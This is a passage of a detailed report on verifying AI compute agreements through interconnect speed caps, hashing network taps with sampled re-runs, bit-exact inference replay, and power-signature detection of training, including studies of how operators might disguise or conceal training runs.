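In another test, a published training method that needs much less communication moved only about a hundredth as much data. Its peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes a second were still far above the limit, and the monitor flagged it. The test covered one method on two servers, so it does not establish a detection rate. Further advances in distributed training could narrow the gap between training and inference that the limit depends on.

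The limits would need adjusting before use on a busy site. If the image generator had received one request a second, its peaks would probably have reached 1.4 megabytes a second, exceeding the limit. Even at the tested rate, an hour of continuous traffic at the peak level would total about 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second for real agreements, which is also slightly too low for their own example of 72 busy chips, which would need 11.5 megabits a second. They would let an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its work requires one.

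Loading a model's weights is a harder exception, because it pushed even legitimate inference over the limit. At 2 bytes per parameter, R1's weights would take more than 15 days to load at 1 megabyte a second, so an operator could hardly replace a failed rack or install a new version. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. Such a server could help tell loading from training, since loading sends data in only one direction.

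### What the experiment leaves open

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable". The monitor ran on machines the operator would control, so a dishonest operator could report false readings. They say a company could install it voluntarily within a few weeks, but an agreement between rival governments would need much more secure equipment.

The test also used only two servers, without NVLink, while a real inference system may spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers. The test did not cover research, which takes up a large share of AI companies' chips, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. A weather model that divides the atmosphere among many servers has to exchange results between them constantly, so it might look more like training than inference.

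Reinforcement learning could be a bigger problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that worked. Only the adjustments need the heavy exchange of gradients. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small number of weights, so it has much less to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and accept that the limit may not work against either.

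An agreement's limit on interconnect speed might reliably stop developers from training large models from scratch but not from improving existing ones. They could then still make their systems considerably more capable. An authority could accurately describe the rule as a limit on one kind of training, but it could not use the readings to certify that a site did no training.

### A cap for each rack

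Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more detailed design, which the company has not yet built. The design would divide a data centre into "pods" just large enough to run the biggest model that the rules allow. In the paper's example, each pod is one Nvidia rack of 72 chips, for a model of 6 trillion parameters. Each rack would have an outside connection of 1 gigabit a second, or 125 megabytes a second.

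This cap is 125 times the one in the four-chip experiment, though it serves 18 times as many chips. The design leaves more room for long conversations and images. The most demanding legitimate case is a rack that receives many images, which could need 30 to 60 megabytes a second.

Even at the higher cap, gradients would move very slowly. The table gives the time needed to send one set for R1:

| Connection | Speed | Time to send 1.342 terabytes |
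|---|---|---|
| Meta's back-end network, 72 chips | 7.2 terabytes a second | 0.2 seconds |
| One 400-gigabit port | 50 gigabytes a second | 27 seconds |
| Lucid Computing's cap for a rack | 125 megabytes a second | 3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit | 1 megabyte a second | 15.5 days |

The design also limits memory. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Lucid Computing considers a developer trying to train a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the permitted size. Training it at 8 bytes per parameter would take 480 terabytes of memory, but a rack has only 13.5 terabytes of fast memory attached to its chips. A single copy of the model would have to be spread across about 36 racks, and the constant traffic within that copy would also have to cross the slow connections.

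A special router would send each user's request to a randomly chosen rack, making it hard for racks to pass intermediate results to one another. Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would make the larger training run take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. The figure comes from an analysis the company generated with Anthropic's Claude, not from a measurement. The same analysis gives about 140 times under more generous assumptions about unproven techniques. Both estimates are inversely proportional to the cap, so raising it from one gigabit a second to 10 would divide them by ten.

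A factor of 350 would be a serious obstacle. In the example, an unrestricted run would take three months on about 32,000 chips. Under the limits, it would take nearly four years even on 720,000 chips.

A rack can train smaller models without using its outside connection. At the 14 bytes per parameter used earlier for checkpoints, its 13.5 terabytes of memory could hold the weights and working values of a model with about 960 billion parameters, if it held no other data. At the computing speed that Lucid Computing assumes, one rack would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months. A developer might not want to wait that long, but the rack would never exceed its cap. The design aims only to stop models larger than those already in use.

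### The cost to ordinary users

Under most proposals for interconnect limits, inference is supposed to continue much as before. This is plausible for simple text requests, but modern systems do more than answer these, and some of their methods depend on moving data between racks.

Nvidia, for example, markets its Dynamo software partly as a way to scale two stages of inference separately, reading the prompt and writing the answer. An operator that puts these stages on different racks has to send the KV cache, the saved intermediate results, between them. Under a low speed limit, the operator would have to keep both stages in the same group and lose some flexibility.

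Random routing also adds overhead. If each message in a conversation goes to a different rack, the new rack has no record of the earlier messages and must receive and process the entire conversation again. Lucid Computing allowed for the extra traffic when it set the cap, but the repeated computing could be substantial for AI agents that work on one task for hours. The company says the effect on performance needs more research.

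The design also forbids the racks from connecting to the internet. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, a server outside the rack has to do it and send the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing thinks developers could manage this with modest changes. It expects much more disruption for researchers who need to install software or examine a running model, and they would have to work somewhere else.

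### What suppliers would have to build

Rate limits are an ordinary feature of network equipment, and an administrator can change them in seconds. For oversight, suppliers would have to put a limit on every route out of the group and make sure the operator cannot lift it.

The network card is a natural place for a speed limit, but a server has several. Nvidia's specification for the trays in its GB300 racks, *Appendix B*, lists four AI chips per tray, with four ConnectX-8 cards for the back-end network and one BlueField-3 for storage and management. BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes as a programmable network processor that takes over work from a server's main processor. A limit on the BlueField alone would leave the four faster cards unrestricted. Nvidia would have to put a permanent limit in those cards too, or sell trays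 without them.

Trays in the same rack also exchange data over NVLink. A tray could be a separate group only if Nvidia disabled those links, and its four chips would then be too few for the largest models. The rack is therefore the more practical unit. Using racks also requires fewer limiters, because a site with 83,000 chips would have about 1,150 racks of 72 chips but more than 20,000 trays.

A device outside the server would be harder for the operator's software to interfere with. AMD already sells a DPU, the Pensando Salina, that can sit in the path of the network traffic. In this arrangement it takes only electricity from the server, needs no software there and receives its instructions over the network. Whoever has the management password can still change the limit, so the supplier would have to let the verifier hold the password or require both sides to approve a change.

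Cloud companies that rent out whole servers need what Nvidia calls "trusted control points" to stop one customer from interfering with another's resources, and Nvidia sells BlueField Astra for this purpose. The same kind of control could prevent customers from changing a limit on interconnect speed. It would be less useful at a company that trains on its own machines, as Meta does.

Switch makers could build the limit into their products instead, which would cover every server connected to the switch. A separate limiter with a few standard ports would also work with switches that operators design themselves, and small suppliers could make it.

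Rival governments might not trust each other's limiters. Lucid Computing suggests that they could connect two in series, one made by each party, so that traffic could never move faster than the lower of the two limits. The devices would only count the traffic, so the operator could encrypt it. However, a fault in either one could cut off a rack. Suppliers would have to keep spares that both parties had inspected, or a repair could take days.

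The equipment would also need protection from physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out several designs, including a secure enclosure and a version that repurposes the network card. The enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes the general idea as a secure processor beside each AI chip, which could control which other chips it communicates with. It estimated that one such design could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips.

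Until equipment like this exists, inspectors would have to look inside the servers for undeclared network parts, including wireless ones, and use cameras and surprise visits to check that nobody added any later. Order records from switch vendors could help them decide where to look, since a site that had promised to run only small, separate groups would have little use for a large back-end network.

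Operators have their own reason to want such limits, because a cap on outgoing traffic also slows down anyone trying to steal a model. Anthropic already uses bandwidth controls as part of its security measures, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. But oversight and theft prevention need different caps. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples has 2 terabytes of weights, which would take 23 days to transfer out at 1 megabyte a second but less than four and a half hours at Lucid Computing's cap.

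### Amodo's limiter

In 2026, Amodo built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit traffic for each tray of a server rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it worked and regard it as support for their own results. Amodo's limiter runs on a network processor, whereas the one in their experiment ran as a program on the server. Running their training and inference tests on a cluster with Amodo's limiter would combine the two approaches.

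A data processing unit (DPU) should be able to enforce a speed limit easily, because it only has to count and delay data. Fingerprinting the content is much harder. In Amodo Design's tests, a BlueField-3 DPU managed about 162 gigabits a second using its built-in encryption hardware, well short of the 400 the firm wanted. But the operator still controls a DPU in its own building unless the DPU's software is locked and someone checks the cables around it.

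The next tests should involve people trying to break the system. Lucid Computing plans to build a working version of its design and try it on a partner's cluster. According to Amodo Design, Lucid already runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

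## Network taps that record what a data centre does

Speed limits restrict how much data chips exchange but do not show which models the chips run. A network tap could provide evidence of this by fingerprinting the traffic, without the verifier having to see any prompts, code or model weights. Operators can fit taps to many optical cables without their switch vendor's help, but not to the copper cables inside a rack.

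### From a declaration to a re-run

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how such a scheme might work between rival governments. The operator declares which models it runs, and with what code and data. Taps on its cables then compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string, often 256 bits long, calculated from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, a small change produces a completely different one, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data.

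Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot:

1. The question enters the cluster and the answer leaves it through a tapped cable. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets an identical copy and recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
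3. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching traffic into a closed computing facility that both sides guard.
5. Computers in the facility check that the traffic produces the recorded hashes, then put the same question to the declared model and compare the answers.
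6. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

The hashes prevent the operator from inventing a more innocent record later. If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied, recorded the wrong software version or had a hardware fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate, since treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy an agreement.

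The closed facility could be as small as three server racks inside the operator's own data centre. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer they trust, and each computer would be built from different parts. The three computers would receive the same data, and their verdicts would have to match before any result left the facility. Ordinary AI chips could do the heavy calculations even if nobody trusted them. A simpler, trusted machine would withhold the expected answer from the chips and compare it with their output, so a compromised chip would not have access to the answer it needed to fake.

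This facility has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where a system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from warheads and shows inspectors only whether a warhead passed.

### How many records to check

An operator that wants to cheat secretly has to get past every check, so the verifier can re-run a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example:

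- 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records.
- 1,000 checks have a 63% chance if it falsifies 0.1%.
- 3,000 checks raise that to 95%.

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is what 100 chips could do running continuously. At the speed assumed earlier for rented H100s, those 100 chips would need about eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The calculation of the number of checks also assumes that the records cover all the work and that a re-run always exposes a false record.

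Checking training takes much more computing than checking chatbot answers. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the training between two consecutive checkpoints. The 60 servers that trained Solar Open saved a checkpoint about every 133 minutes, so a single server would need about five and a half days to repeat that work, if the model fitted in its memory. A verifier could therefore check far fewer stretches of training than chatbot answers. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might prepare false training records that pass a re-run. They list further tests, including whether a checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data especially well, as a genuine one should.

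### Outside links, storage or the back-end network

The best published cost estimates are by nacicankaya, who also proposed the scheme, so they are not an independent check on whether it is practical.

| Where the taps go | What passes through them | Difficulty | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, instructions and files | Low | Under 0.01% |
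| Storage network | Datasets, model weights and checkpoints | Moderate, because traffic comes in large bursts | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links in the back-end network | Gradients and other intermediate results | High; taps can only sample the traffic | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Exchanges between neighbouring chips | Very high; needs the vendors' help | No estimate |

For the $38 billion one-gigawatt site described earlier, these shares come to less than $4 million for the outside links, $114–190 million for storage and $76–570 million for the back-end network.

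A data centre's links to the outside are cheap to tap because text needs little bandwidth. A unit of 256 H100-class chips serving users at full capacity sends out less than 1 gigabit a second, and 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. Even allowing for 100 times as much traffic, nacicankaya estimates that the parts would cost $885,000, while the data centre used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion. The main uncertainty is how much other traffic, such as file transfers and engineers' remote sessions, crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre.

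These taps also cover the most informative traffic, since a prompt and its answer show directly what a model was doing. They make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed, but they do not by themselves prevent that work.

Taps on storage links would provide much stronger evidence than the checkpoint bursts discussed earlier, because the operator would have to produce the actual datasets and model files on request. In nacicankaya's example, the storage ports of a 256-chip unit could in theory carry 25.6 terabits a second, but the taps would handle only about 3 terabits a second, twice the expected average traffic. Several units would share the tapping equipment, and the operator would have to avoid running all their storage links at full speed at once.

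nacicankaya gives two ranges for the cost of these taps, 0.3–0.5% and 0.6–0.75%. The listed parts cost roughly $35,000–60,000 for a unit worth $12 million, which supports the lower range. If the storage network has no suitable optical link, new transceivers would add about 0.3%.

**Back-end network.** The links from one 256-chip unit to the rest of the back-end network can carry about 205 terabits a second, which is more than 200,000 times the unit's traffic to users and far too much to store in full. nacicankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. Even if the equipment recorded only 0.01% of the traffic, the operator could not predict which part.

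A single captured set of gradients is distinctive enough to compare with the declared training run. The operator would have to label each transfer with its job, training step and position in the model so that the verifier knows what to compare it with. This arrangement would cost about 0.2% of the unit's price. Taps closer to the chips would cost more, because there are more links and many need new transceivers.

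The best place for taps also depends on what the data centre does. Inference can run in separate groups of a few hundred chips, with taps on each group's outside links. A large training run may use all of a cluster's chips as one group, so the verifier would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the storage and back-end networks.

### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

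The operator will not want a verifier's chip reading its customers' messages, and the verifier has little reason to believe hashes from the operator's chip. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but is extremely hard to build. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits.

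*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for the outside links that avoids the problem. The gateway uses optical splitters, which send part of the light in one fibre into another. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. Whoever holds the extra fibre can read everything on the link but cannot change it.

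The verifier supplies the chip that computes the hashes. A splitter on the chip's output gives the operator a copy. The operator has the original traffic, so it can check that the chip sent correct hashes and no stolen data. The hashes then pass through the operator's device, which sends them on at fixed times so that the chip cannot leak secrets through its timing. Another splitter after this device lets the verifier check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

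The gateway also overwrites technical settings in the data centre's outgoing messages, because an operator could use them to hide information. Some of these settings must be random for security, but neither side would accept random numbers chosen by the other. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Both sides can check their copies of the traffic to confirm that the gateway used the combined number.

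The gateway would sit inside the building, at a point where the operator has already removed the encryption that protects data on the internet. It would hash messages in groups. In one example, each group holds 150 packets of one token each. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To check that hash, the facility would have to re-run both questions. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computing for each check.

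Storing the records could cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 chips would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes and cost about €22.5 million at early-2026 prices. They consider this pessimistic because it assumes that the operator sends and stores every token separately in about 200 bytes of packaging. Compressing the data and putting more tokens in each message could reduce the figure by several orders of magnitude.

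### Tests so far

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software. The simulation runs at about 39 megabits a second, and a single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. They think a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server for the re-runs.

Some of the parts already work at higher speeds. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable switch into a traffic cleaner that can handle 100-gigabit links. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about an eighth of a $4,000 reconfigurable chip could hash 410 gigabits a second. Amodo Design's test of traffic fingerprinting on a network processor, described earlier, reached only 162 gigabits a second. The test used different hardware, so it does not refute the estimate, but it shows why someone needs to build the gateway.

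Since then, engineering progress has mostly been on separate components. Amodo is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of current AI networks. Cankaya's working paper, written after the gateway design, says that nobody has yet built a traffic cleaner directly into a reconfigurable chip. It also calls for specialists to attack the complete system, which would be a much harder test than running it with a cooperative operator.

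### What vendors would have to change

Splitters for optical links are ordinary commercial products. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* describes models for links of up to 400 gigabits a second that split the light in ratios from 50:50 to 90:10. A 70:30 splitter typically weakens the network's signal by about 2 decibels, which leaves around 63% of the light.

Many AI links have little light to spare. nacicankaya calculates that links between groups of servers can usually tolerate a 90:10 or 95:5 split. Shorter links within a group often use a cheaper fibre called multimode. With direct cabling, these could tolerate only a 95:5 split, which is outside NEOX's range. Meta's measurements of its own network show that some links receive much less light than others, so a splitter would make the weakest links fail more often. Since one failed link can interrupt a training job, the lost computing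 time could cost more than the taps.

Replacing the multimode parts at one level of the back-end network would add about 1% to a data centre's total cost. Choosing tap-compatible parts during construction would add only about 0.1%. A government that might want taps later could therefore save operators a lot of money by setting a standard for new data centres now. Transceiver makers already sell these parts, and the industry is moving towards them anyway because they suit faster links.

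Google's AI chips are harder to tap than most because their optical links send data in both directions through one fibre and leave very little light for a tap. A single group can contain more than 9,000 chips, so it could complete a frontier training run without sending gradients past a tap outside the group.

Copper links need the vendors' help. Inside a rack like Nvidia's NVL72, 72 chips exchange data as electrical signals that a passive splitter cannot copy. nacicankaya considers two ways to tap them:

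- **Change the switch chip.** Its maker could add a monitoring port that copies a sample of the traffic. This would not slow the network, but only the maker can change a proprietary chip. For NVLink, that means Nvidia.
- **Change the signal repeater.** A repeater, or retimer, cleans up an electrical signal partway along a link. Credo planned to start producing one fast enough for the newest links in the third quarter of 2026. Standard repeaters have no port for copying the data, so their makers would have to add one. Current designs also delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 12 metres through fibre, on a link that is usually less than 5 metres long.

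Either change would take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Installing the new parts would take longer, and racks already in use would need replacement hardware. Baker and colleagues agree that tapping all communication between chips would mean redesigning proprietary equipment. They think taps further from the chips might mainly support re-runs of declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another check that would probably need custom network equipment. This check would let data flow only forwards between chips that hold successive parts of a model, whereas training also has to send data backwards.

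A tap inside a switch chip would also lose the splitter's main advantage, because an inspector can't prove as simply that a complex chip contains nothing harmful. Rival governments would again need a chip they both trusted. This would be less of a problem for a national regulator. The United States could require Nvidia by law to add a monitoring port, much as it requires makers of telephone switches to supply interception features.

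The share of traffic on copper is likely to grow. nacicankaya expects Nvidia to increase the number of chips in one copper-connected system from 72 to 576, which would leave optical taps unable to record more of the exchanges between chips. Unless vendors change their products, verifiers will have to rely more on the outside links and the storage network.

### Stock exchanges and secret networks

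Financial markets already use taps to keep evidence. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has 60 Arista 7130 devices that copy, timestamp and record traffic on its network. European market rules require timestamped records for audits, and some traders have a strong motive to hide what they did. Arista, a major supplier of AI networks, therefore has experience with this kind of monitoring.

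Deutsche Börse taps its own network to record other companies' trades, whereas the verifier of an AI agreement would suspect the operator itself, which owns the building, controls the cables and employs most of the people inside. The exchange's taps are good evidence that the equipment can keep up with fast traffic, but much weaker evidence that it would keep working if the owner tried to defeat it.

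Hardware made for military networks offers some help with that problem. The German company Infodas makes a network card built around a reconfigurable chip. A secure facility sets up the chip's circuits only after manufacture, which makes it harder for anyone in the supply chain to plant something useful in advance. Germany has approved the card for handling German, EU and NATO secrets. A rival government would hardly trust the card, but it wouldn't need to, because the gateway requires each side to trust only its own chips.

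Telephone companies use taps too. Subsentio, which helps American telecoms companies carry out wiretaps, has passive probes at about 100 service providers. These probes carry the risk seen in the Athens case because they deliver the content of communications, whereas an AI tap would send out only hashes.

### Getting exactly the same answer

The scheme works best if a re-run reproduces the original answer exactly. AI chips make this difficult because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a chip rounded to whole numbers, adding 10 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 10. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first would give 0.8, which rounds to 1, for a total of 11. Real rounding errors are tiny, but one can still change a word in an answer and then everything after it.

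The order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip processes at once, known as the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which Cankaya also wrote, reports that a verifier can reproduce outputs from Nvidia chips bit for bit if the operator records these details and avoids certain operations whose order varies by chance. The operator would not have to choose slower settings. Most of the details rarely change, so the operator would mainly need to log the batch size continuously, which is a single number.

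The re-run could use the same type of chip or imitate its rounding in software. Cankaya's imitation is a proof of concept for a model with about 4 billion parameters and is not yet efficient. One expert told Baker and colleagues that fully emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using the chip itself, so full emulation would be practical only for very small samples.

Other developers have designed inference systems from the start to give repeatable answers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one in which operators fix the exact versions of their software and turn off features that automatically choose the fastest method. A verifier then only has to compare two outputs. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (November 2026) avoids the rounding problem by calculating with whole numbers, and its open-source software gives identical results on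 different machines. The company Pelloran sells a system built on it that includes auditing. But an operator would have to run its models in this form, whereas the logging approach works with much of the software companies already use.

Exact replay of inference therefore looks much more achievable than it did a year ago. If the verifier can reproduce every token, an operator also has much less room for hidden signalling. Cankaya and colleagues found that, once the gateway had cleaned the traffic, small, unexplained differences in a model's answers were by far the largest remaining opportunity to hide information. Training is harder to reproduce, and the verifier may have to accept results that are close but not identical.

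### Unmonitored links and private data

Taps are useful only if the data have no other way out. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and sensors watch the building, and that inspectors check the cabling. The fibre-leasing contracts discussed earlier could help the verifier check that every leased link has a tap, but they would not reveal a cable the operator laid itself.

The verifier also has to account for the cluster's time. If declared jobs explain nearly all the computing the chips could have done, little capacity remains for anything else. Baker and colleagues would estimate that capacity from physical measurements such as power use, and expect a substantial margin of error. They recommend such methods where a small amount of undeclared computing would not be a serious problem.

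Privacy is a problem even though the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier could guess a very short message by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing more text together. A more basic problem is that the operator has to keep the original traffic, perhaps for years, while some AI companies promise customers not to log their prompts or to erase them immediately. These companies would have to change those promises or get an exemption, and hackers and courts, as well as verifiers, would want access to the stored prompts.

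Secrets could also leak from the closed facility, because the verifier's equipment there works directly on customers' data and model weights. Putting one in every data centre would keep the data on site but create many facilities to guard. A shared facility would be easier to protect, but operators would have to send it their most sensitive files.

Cankaya's long-term alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, with which the operator could prove mathematically that it had run a declared model correctly without giving the verifier's equipment any private data. These proofs still take a great deal of computing. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, the 3,000 checks in the earlier example would keep the chip busy for 28 days, and frontier models are far larger.

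## Detecting training from electric power

Power meters demand much less of an operator than network taps, which require it to store its traffic for months and let a verifier re-run samples of it. The meters record no prompts, code or weights, and an inspector can clamp some kinds around a cable without switching anything off. But the verifier learns at most what kind of work a cluster is doing. When Ansari reviewed power monitoring in April 2026, no published study had measured how often it misclassifies other work as training. Three studies have since reported initial figures.

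### Why training makes power rise and fall

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) published power readings from a large training job on H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. The chips drew close to their maximum rated power while computing and could fall close to idle power while exchanging gradients. Most of the variation had a frequency between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so each cycle of rising and falling power took between a third of a second and five seconds.

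An outside observer can see this pattern because the chips keep time with each other. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips typically varies by 300 watts:

- If they all vary in step: 10,000 × 300 watts = 3 megawatts
- If they vary independently: √10,000 × 300 watts = 30 kilowatts

Independent variations partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

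During inference, chips' power use varies much more independently than in training. Separate groups of chips answer different users, and serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work keeps changing even within a group. A long prompt causes a short burst of power use, but the timing of these bursts depends on when users send prompts. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns".

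Checkpoints add a slower pattern to the power draw of training. According to Uptime Institute, power drops steeply when a large cluster saves a checkpoint and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Even a fairly slow meter could record those dips.

### On the chip, at the cable and at the building

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. A classifier that combined the votes of 400 decision trees correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not.

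Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work and tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen. It was right about 92% of the time on average. In the hardest cases, where the people disguising the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected 43–87% of the training. When training used several chips, it detected at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, although the largest test used only eight chips.

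The main weakness is that the readings pass through software on the server. A cloud company's tenants do not control that software, but a company training on its own machines does. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to such a company only if secure hardware protects the readings from the chip to the verifier.

An external probe avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

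The probe cannot register changes slower than 34 hertz, so it did not use the once-a-second pulse. Training stood out mostly because of the optimizer update, the part of each step when the chip changes the model's weights. Memory speed limits this part, so the chip briefly draws less power, which leaves a distinctive trace.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of disguised training. When the classifier had not seen the disguise before, it detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it may not work as well on a new one. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

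The equipment could be fairly cheap, because accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. That is about 39,000 readings a second, fewer than an ordinary sound card takes. But each probe covers one chip, and Meta's cluster has 83,000 chips. The probes may also not fit those chips. The H200 in the test was a plug-in card with its own power cable, while chips in racks like Meta's draw power through a circuit board from a shared supply, so there may be no separate cable to clamp a probe around.

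A meter on a building's power supply would cover thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data by comparing a site whose main job was training with one whose main job was inference. In both, the main job made up 90% of the AI load, and several small training jobs ran in the background.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because overheating chips or congested links can slow every step for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong one that changes slowly between frames. If the operator was not hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The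 detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight kinds of concealment. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but by combining a whole day of readings they still caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Watching for longer would not help catch most of the runs that escaped. In an experiment with a very small language model, this concealment made the developer use 93% more computing to reach the same result, though the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

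All these detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) and uses values from published measurements. Ko and Zhu could not check it against readings from whole facilities because companies keep those private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces.

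The simulated runs also take 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, while many real ones are slower. Uptime Institute describes large power swings every few seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report that the interval between swings can reach tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but they did not test this.

### How many alarms would be false

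A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. If a regulator used it once on each of 10,000 non-training jobs, the result would be:

- 10,000 × 3.06% = 306 false flags

Suppose there are also 10 undeclared training jobs. The classifier caught 98.9% of training in the main test, so it would probably flag all 10. The regulator would then have 316 flags, only about 3% of them correct. With 1,000 training jobs, about 76% of the flags would be correct. The classifier could therefore be useful for sorting jobs at a site that does a lot of training and still be a poor basis for accusing a site that has promised to do none.

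Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute stretches, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. This is why Kimpson and colleagues also tested each day as a whole. Their daily test raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated innocent days. At that rate, an authority watching 1,000 sites would have to investigate one or two false alarms a day.

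Detection could be less accurate at real sites, because the meter detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a program unrelated to AI. Classifiers more elaborate than the one in their main test mislabelled at least 97% of these traces as training. They also found that the power controller on a real A100 chip produces its own rhythm, at about 0.4 hertz.

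An authority could list the known power rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. It could also check flags against other evidence, such as network traffic. A site with a training-like power rhythm but little traffic between its servers is probably not training a large model in the usual way.

### What power smoothing removes

Grid operators and utilities want AI companies to remove the power pulses that a verifier would look for. Large swings in power can damage generators if their frequency matches the natural frequency of a turbine shaft, and they can set off wider oscillations along transmission lines. Data centres therefore smooth their power use for reasons unrelated to hiding training.

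Smoothing weakens the signal, and at one site it seems to have removed it. Ardestani and colleagues report that software on a large Meta training cluster "completely mitigated" the training pulses. The software gives chips extra calculations when they would otherwise draw little power, and slowed training by less than 3%. Moving the meter closer to the chips would not help much, because the chips themselves draw steadier power.

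But Meta's engineers were judging whether the swings could harm the grid, and a detector might pick up pulses far too faint to do that. Running Kimpson and colleagues' method on readings from a cluster that uses smoothing software would show whether it can still detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe might also still work, since it measures much faster changes, but they did not test it with smoothing software.

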